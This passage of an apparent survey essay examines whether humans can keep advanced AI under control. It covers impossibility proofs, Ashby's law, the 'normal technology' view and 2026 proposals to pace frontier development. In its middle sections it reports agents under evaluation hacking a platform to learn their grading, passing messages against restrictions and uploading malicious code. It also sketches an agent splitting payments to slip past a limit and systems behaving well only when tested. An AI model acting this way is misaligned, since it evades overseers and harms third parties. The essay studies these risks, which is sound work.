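Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can run any program and can take at least one harmful action. A related result, Rice's theorem, extends the conclusion from harm to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. It therefore rules out what *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) calls a universal alignment verifier, an algorithm that decides whether any given program behaves safely.

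*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a simple example. A short program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. No such number exists if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. But the conjecture is unproved, so nobody can certify that the program will leave the safe shut.

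### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is sound, but it applies to a checker that must handle all programs. People may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe, especially if they design it with the proof in mind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should build only from the set of provably aligned systems, and should use designs that always halt, so that questions about their behaviour can be answered. However, a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

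One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. They pointed to "busy beavers", the programs of a given small size that write the most symbols before they stop. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 there were about 40 five-state programs that nobody could prove would run forever. The general problem remains unsolvable, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof by studying the individual programs.

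A checker can also reject whatever it is unsure about, like the cautious gate in the previous section. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition excludes this, because it requires a containment strategy to let harmless programs run. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has a verifier that works like this, refusing any add-on program it cannot prove safe. This approach can block many safe programs. In tests on every model program of a very simple kind, a crude rule never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three internal states to five.

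Time limits help too. If a program may run for only an hour, a checker can find out whether it opens the safe by running it for an hour in a sealed environment. But self-reference again means that no checker can always be right and always be much quicker than running the program. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, and only the checker that ran the program for the full time allowed was right. Real computers are finite, but this helps little, because a machine with just 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

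A more basic reply is that control doesn't have to start with a prediction. A guard who stops anyone who tries to open a safe doesn't need to know in advance who will try. Software monitors work this way when they intercept a forbidden operation as it happens. But the guard has to be able to recognise the attempt and be strong enough to stop it.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps wrongly passed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. The problem is therefore rare in ordinary programs but certain to arise in programs written to fool the checker. The sceptics' concern still applies to a superintelligence trying to get past its checkers, because it might write such programs. The proof therefore matters most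 if Aguirre is right that control is adversarial.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject the proposal to use only restricted, provable programs, arguing that a useful superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, or it could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives some mathematical support for such a trade-off. It shows that if a deterministic system never makes a false claim, and people trust it never to make one, there are problems that people can provably solve and the system cannot. But those problems are defined in terms of the system itself, and it is not at all clear that designing a vaccine would involve one.

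Aguirre concedes that a technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory. Developers would have to take extreme care, expand capability gradually, and use formally verified systems, meaning software that has been mathematically proved to meet a written specification. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His conclusion about superintelligence is therefore a forecast about the present course of development, which is a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's that control is impossible.

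Writing the specification is likely to be the hardest part. In the containment proof, harming people is a single labelled operation, like opening the safe. Nobody knows how to write down everything that would count as harm in the real world, and a proof covers only the harms listed in the specification.

One can also accept every impossibility result and still support safeguards. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that it is impossible to control an AI completely, defined as fully predicting its actions and having it obey safety requirements in every possible situation. Haider recommends focusing on monitoring, early detection and an error rate that is small but not zero. Supporters of built-in safeguards also expect failures and would recommend much the same.

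### Ashby's law

Another mathematical argument comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety appeared earlier in the example of the office heater. Let V_D be the number of different disturbances that can occur, V_R the number of different responses open to the regulator, and V_O the number of different outcomes that remain when the regulator does as well as it can. Then

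V_O ≥ V_D / V_R.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, if 1,000 things can go wrong and the regulator has 10 responses, at least 100 different outcomes remain possible. The regulator needs 1,000 responses to hold the outcome to a single value.

When variety is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the law is that the variety left over is at least the variety in the disturbances minus the variety in the responses. The 1,000 agents from the first section took 100,000 actions an hour. If each action is an independent choice among eight equally likely options, it carries three bits, and the agents produce 300,000 bits an hour. A reviewer who makes 60 decisions an hour, also among eight options, supplies 180 bits. At least 299,820 bits an hour are left over, and only more responses would change that figure, however wise the reviewer is.

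However, the law assumes that, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A power switch is designed to break this assumption. It has only two positions, but if it works, "off" produces the same outcome whatever the system might have done next. People also do not need to regulate every difference, since most of those 300,000 bits may be choices of wording that do not matter.

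People can also make V_D smaller by closing channels. If a company cuts the 1,000 possible disturbances to 20 by removing its agents' access to email, payments and the open internet, a regulator with 10 responses could hold the outcomes to as few as two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that effective control does not require a person to approve every action. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can reduce the oversight needed, as long as they still constrain the system when conditions change.

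Closed channels and compulsory approvals may even hold back a more intelligent system more than a less intelligent one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports this from a simulation. To see why, suppose an ordinary agent needs 1,000 hours to solve a problem and a far more capable one needs 10. If both must also wait 90 hours for authorisation, the totals are 1,090 and 100 hours, and the more capable agent goes from being 100 times faster to about 11 times faster.

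The calculation holds only if the wait is compulsory, which sceptics would dispute. A capable system might persuade someone to waive the wait, or find a route that needs no authorisation. People can count and close only the channels they know about, and each one they close makes the system less useful. Ashby's law therefore shows that people who can't increase their own variety have to restrict the system's, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

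### Could safeguards make the fall worse?

If every safeguard will eventually fail, good safeguards might do more harm than bad ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this argument with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only make her fall from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises.

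- Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. The authors have in mind an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Comparison: safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- Common decency: if you expect an action to make things worse, you should not do it.

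Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, the argument that safeguards can make an AI failure worse by postponing it until the system is more powerful. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year and the damage from a failure is the square of its power. A system without safeguards that fails in year 3 does 9 units of damage, but if safeguards postpone the failure to year 10, it does 100. The argument does not count against sterile surgical instruments, because sterilising a scalpel does not help anyone build a more dangerous one. Cappelen and colleagues ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

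Optimists deny that failure is certain. For them to be right, safety must improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a rarer disaster comes later and, on this argument, is worse. If the chance of disaster stays at 1% a year, disaster is certain in the long run. But if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%. In the example above, safeguards reduce the expected damage if they cut the chance of the year-10 failure below 9% and no other failure follows.

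Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, which causing damage does not. And if AI supplies both the threats and the defences, a brief period in which the threats outpace the defences could be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will keep up, but they do not make failure certain, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that their replies may rest on empirical assumptions that need further study.

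Others propose softening the fall, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that harm is much easier to do than to undo, and that deaths cannot be reversed. But they concede that climbing could be a great idea if the mountain had handles that helped the climber up and also let her slow her fall, even though she would fall from higher up. Many of the safeguards in the previous section are meant to work like these handles. A spending limit, or a rule that keeps AI away from weapons and power grids, reduces the damage a system can do at any level of ability, for as long as the limit holds.

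Another objection is that the argument counts only the first failure, when people should care about total harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This reply seems weak because a climber who falls is back on the ground, whereas developers still have systems as powerful as before after an AI accident. If the system without safeguards fails every three years while its power keeps growing, it does 9 + 36 + 81 = 126 units of damage in ten years, more than the 100 from the single late failure. Withholding safeguards helps only if an early accident persuades people to stop or change course, and a small accident might not.

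The comparison premise holds for only some safeguards. It applies to measures that make AI seem safe enough to attract more money and so speed up the development of stronger systems, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues raise themselves. A ceiling on capability or an agreed delay would instead hold back the development of stronger systems, so the premise fails for them. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support.

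## The view that ordinary institutions will be enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect drastic restrictions on AI to do more harm than good. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, mostly with methods that already work on other technologies. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to transform work over several decades.

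### Capability and power

Aguirre and Yampolskiy argue that a system far more intelligent than people will sooner or later escape their control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the question should be about power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. They see no useful sense in which the system is more intelligent than those people.

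They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But capability leads to a loss of control only if it first gives the AI power, and they think people can prevent that. An AI might draft loan agreements better than any banker and still be unable to make a loan, if the bank's software releases money only when an officer approves. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that many such limits lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

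Proponents of this view also don't think overseers need to match a system's intelligence. Controlling a nuclear reactor requires some responses faster than any human's, so engineers leave those to narrow automatic controls while people stay in charge of the plant. Programs that search software for security flaws have worked for years at a scale no unaided person could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders have made them a standard part of their work.

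Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where a human who teams up with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, since an AI that could talk anyone into anything could obtain power that nobody meant to give it, but it is also harder to test. They argue that experiments in which AI persuades people to give money to charity do not settle the question, because people often give willingly.

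### Familiar tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against both requiring a person to approve every action and relying on the model's own judgement. A person who has to approve everything usually starts doing so without checking, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. The model lacks information it would need to judge whether a request is harmful. For example, it can't determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. They argue that the main defences should therefore be things like spam filters, browser warnings and staff training.

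They would also borrow safeguards that fall between these extremes from engineering and computer security. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when it crosses a set threshold. Stock markets added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a harmless state. For example, a railway signal turns red when it loses power.

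Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* compares this to a new employee's key, which opens only that employee's office. The lock works even if the employee is smarter than the employer. Some coding agents already run inside a virtual machine, an isolated, simulated computer, so users do not have to approve each step.

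Companies also need a reason to use these tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Regulation ended this by making companies bear that cost themselves, and liability is one way to do so. Suppose a safeguard costs a company £2 million a year and prevents accidents that would cost outsiders £10 million. Leaving it out saves the company £2 million if it isn't liable for the accidents, but results in a net loss of £8 million if it is fully liable.

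Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, overtook Cruise and Uber. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media fits the pattern badly, because researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

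Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. A 1% yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster is an expected loss of £1 billion a year, but a company worth £5 billion can lose no more than £5 billion, so its own expected loss is only £50 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very powerful company's bankruptcy would be little consolation after a catastrophe, which is one reason they want to keep AI from becoming concentrated in a few firms.

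Their broader policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. Against biological attacks, for example, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI.

### Time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and then retrain their workers.

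They see the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. These figures predate the spread of AI agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026, but they show why the number of people who can use a system is a poor measure of how much work it does.

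AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a common response to sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that caution to give institutions time to learn.

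*AI is not normal technology* objects that none of this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, and that its effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is logically fair, but it gives no indication of when the gradual period would end.

### Harms that do not wait for adoption

A more damaging reply is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point for deliberate attacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), because an attacker does not have to redesign a factory or retrain a workforce. For attacks, their case depends on resilience and on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

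AI systems can also do harm before anyone adopts them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were still being evaluated hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions.

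They are probably right about the precautions, but the incident also shows how a system that plans differs from a tool that fails. Trading programs do not usually try to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. Suppose a bank blocks any payment above £10,000. This stops a faulty program that tries to send £50,000, but an agent might send ten payments of £5,000 instead. The bank can add a daily limit if somebody thinks of the trick in time. The agent need not be hostile to work around a limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that extra resources, wider access and continued operation can help with many different tasks, so a system may seek them as means to an end.

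Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system has to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly will soon be taken out of use. This process removes systems that misbehave openly, but not those that behave well only when tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem. Defenders can inspect the system's internals, use other AI to look for deception, and put more barriers between the system and anything important. These measures all help, but they depend on inspection improving at least as fast as deception.

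### When AI does the research

If AI can improve AI, capability may grow much faster than institutions are used to. Adoption is also unusually easy for AI companies, because they can put their own agents to work without persuading outside customers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, and an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before selling shares to the public.

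Narayanan and Kapoor have grown more cautious about self-improvement. In 2025 they barely discussed it because they thought it could not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends their framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern of the past. This exception is large because it covers the situation in which the sceptics expect people to lose control.

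People who hold this view have evidence that AI research is not yet fully automated. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked results, where AI has improved quickly. But the rejected papers came from models available by July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

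Even someone who doubts that AI will soon do research by itself has reason to prepare for it. A forecaster who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within two years at 20% thinks it unlikely, but that chance is high enough to want safeguards ready in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the figure, because there are no comparable past events or precise models to base it on.

### What 2026 did to the 2025 claims

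The claim about slow economic change has held up best. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted it in 2026, citing average American growth and unemployment below 5%. These figures measure output and jobs, and they provide little evidence about whether people can stop an AI system.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that the year's incidents support their expectation of continuity, meaning that warning signs appear before disasters. They argue that the rogue agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and that the public reaction was fierce. That seems right about these agents, but it does not show that later ones will be as easy to catch or that companies will change their behaviour in response to the incidents.

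Other claims came out of the year weaker:

- In 2025 they located AI's risks mainly in deployment. They now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.
- They expected market forces to do much of the work of keeping AI under control. They now admit to having been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
- They thought that AI often favours defenders in cybersecurity, who can test their own systems first. They now consider it plausible that more capable agents will upset this balance, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in this field.

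The last of these most weakens the distinction between capability and power, because an agent that can break into computers can turn that capability fairly directly into power by taking access that nobody granted it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that cyberattacks are special because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they call for urgent defences, but they still prefer to deal with each such danger separately. They also still expect more from better control than from better alignment. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard, but they now describe controlling more capable agents as an unsolved problem that needs investment.

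### If institutions prove slower than the systems

Narayanan and Kapoor already doubt that governments are ready. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the American government bad at all three. When they replied to Thompson earlier in 2026, they could not point to concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and colleagues now say that institutions need serious reform.

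If the reforms came too late, they would first have to give up their claim that people need not worry much about how fast capabilities develop. They would also have to reconsider their support for open models, which anyone can download and run. They favour such models partly because these spread power and help defenders. But they acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control, and nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation.

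They would then need government action they call extraordinary, meaning action that restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not directly cause it, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. In their reply to Thompson, they warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into such measures, and that limits on who can obtain powerful AI would gain a few months at most.

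Defenders of this view could still maintain that people had the means to control AI and failed to use them in time. But they would have to accept that somebody had to slow the systems down until institutions caught up.

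## The view that capability must wait for oversight

If AI is outgrowing oversight, people can try to improve oversight faster or delay more capable AI. Supporters of delay think the most important safeguard is time, because testing a shutdown mechanism, training auditors and passing laws all take a while. They disagree about how long to wait. Some want to pace development, letting it continue at a rate that safety work can match. Others want to prohibit superintelligence until developers show they can control it.

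A short delay achieves little if development then returns to its old speed. Suppose AI capability grows by 10 units a year and the level of capability that overseers can handle grows by 4, so the gap between them widens by 6. If developers stop for six months while safety research continues, the gap narrows by 2 units, but four months after they resume it is as wide as before. If they instead slow to 5 units a year, the gap still widens. To close it, they have to keep growth below 4 units a year.

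### Pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter's aim as a company, in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

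Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

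1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment. He does not think a delay would have done so in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By this argument, a delay is most useful once systems are capable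 enough to show how they fail but not yet capable enough to do irreparable damage.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
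- **Embedded evaluators:** the access that Amodei proposed in September becomes compulsory.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the government holds back models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

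The speed limit is meant to separate ordinary uses of AI in research from full self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, for example. In full self-improvement, a model could build its successor, and that successor could build the next, without human involvement or understanding. A mandatory wait would give people time to examine each model before it helps to build a stronger one.

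### Prohibition until control is shown

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre directs, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty the following month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervises those above 10²². Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years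 to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use for a banned run. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it would let small clusters do the work of large ones.

In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has urged colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

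Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and people would lose great benefits. He also believes developers can make AI safe, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees mainly about how long the safety work will take. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing.

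If one or two years of safety research would be enough, a national slowdown might provide most of that time, but if the research will take ten years, only an international agreement can. Researchers don't know how long it will take, and this uncertainty favours a longer delay if a mistake would be irreversible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, because slowing to 50 km/h does not avert the danger.

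A conditional ban also raises the problem of how anyone could show that its condition has been met. If Yampolskiy is right that complete control is impossible, a ban that requires it would be permanent. If the standard is lower, experts would have to agree on it and judge a superintelligence from tests on weaker systems. Supporters can accept this difficulty because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build a superintelligence. But the longer the ban lasts, the more its success depends on governments continuing to enforce it.

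### How much time a wait buys

Anthropic has started to apply some of Amodei's proposals to itself. It has postponed its next model's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security aren't good enough by January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

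The AI Futures Project has estimated how much difference these measures would make. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
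| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run that starts in January can use any better methods found in the meantime.

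Waiting periods lose some of their effect for a similar reason, since companies continue their research with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do 60 days' worth of work instead of 72. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 12 days' worth in ten days, so the wait delays them by only ten days. If the new model instead tripled the speed of research, the same wait would delay them by 40 days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison is fair in that the wait slows development most when self-improvement is fastest.

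Even so, 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time. The estimates in the table are uncertain and do not confirm one another, since they all come from the same group's model. But regardless of the model, a company that can continue its research by other means loses less time than the length of the wait. Amodei's proposed law could still provide more time if the agency lengthened the wait or the government blocked models outright.

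### Promises under competition

Companies that would all prefer a slower race may still keep racing. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies might each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 instead of 3.

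A penalty of 2 for racing would reverse this. A company that raced alone would then get 2 instead of the 3 it would get by slowing down, and if both raced, each would get −1. But if inspectors catch a racing company less than half the time, the expected penalty is below 1 and racing is again the better choice. This is why both versions of the view depend on government enforcement and verification.

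Anthropic has given way to this pressure. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It has since voluntarily delayed a training run.

OpenAI has also paused training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the pause and called it the first breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reports. Both companies chose when to stop, which is easier than keeping a promise to stop when a rival is about to overtake them.

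Public support for a slowdown also does not oblige anyone to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible", partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Musk publicly backed Amodei's call in September, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

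In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. Amodei defends the company's strategy by saying it creates a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that running both races is a poor bargain if even the best company's practices are far from adequate. Amodei's promise to stop if safety proves impossible doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic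 would decide whether safety had proved impossible.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected instead that the November plan was "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a cool reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. However, some of Amodei's proposals run against Anthropic's interests. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would not let companies escape liability by complying with the federal law. A waiting period would also burden the leading company most, since it has the most capable model to hold back. But the fixed costs of audits and evaluators weigh more on small developers than on large ones.

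The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a stricter test of the leader's sincerity. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. A rival could still use that model to build a better one, so the frontier could advance, although Howard argues that by definition it would not. But the proposal would keep a slowdown from adding to the leader's power, which Amodei's waiting period does not guarantee.

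### Deciding when the wait begins

A rule that makes developers wait needs a trigger, and legislators have often chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it in advance, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips. California's frontier AI law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

That line now misses some of the models it was meant to catch. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figures include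 training done after pretraining, so developers have not just moved the work to a later stage. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the line.

Lower thresholds only postpone the problem. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research on algorithms as well, although inspectors would find it much harder to track than chips. backslashN worries that a rival agreement, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would let companies publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them.

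Kaplan nonetheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so governments could still slow research by limiting the total compute that companies use for it, even if compute is a poor way to tell which model is dangerous. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capability research to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, capability research's share falls from 66% to 20%. Companies would log what their chips do, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think that basic logs would be too easy to cheat but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

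OpenAI's chief scientist would measure the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model reads text as N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each actual token a probability pᵢ. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

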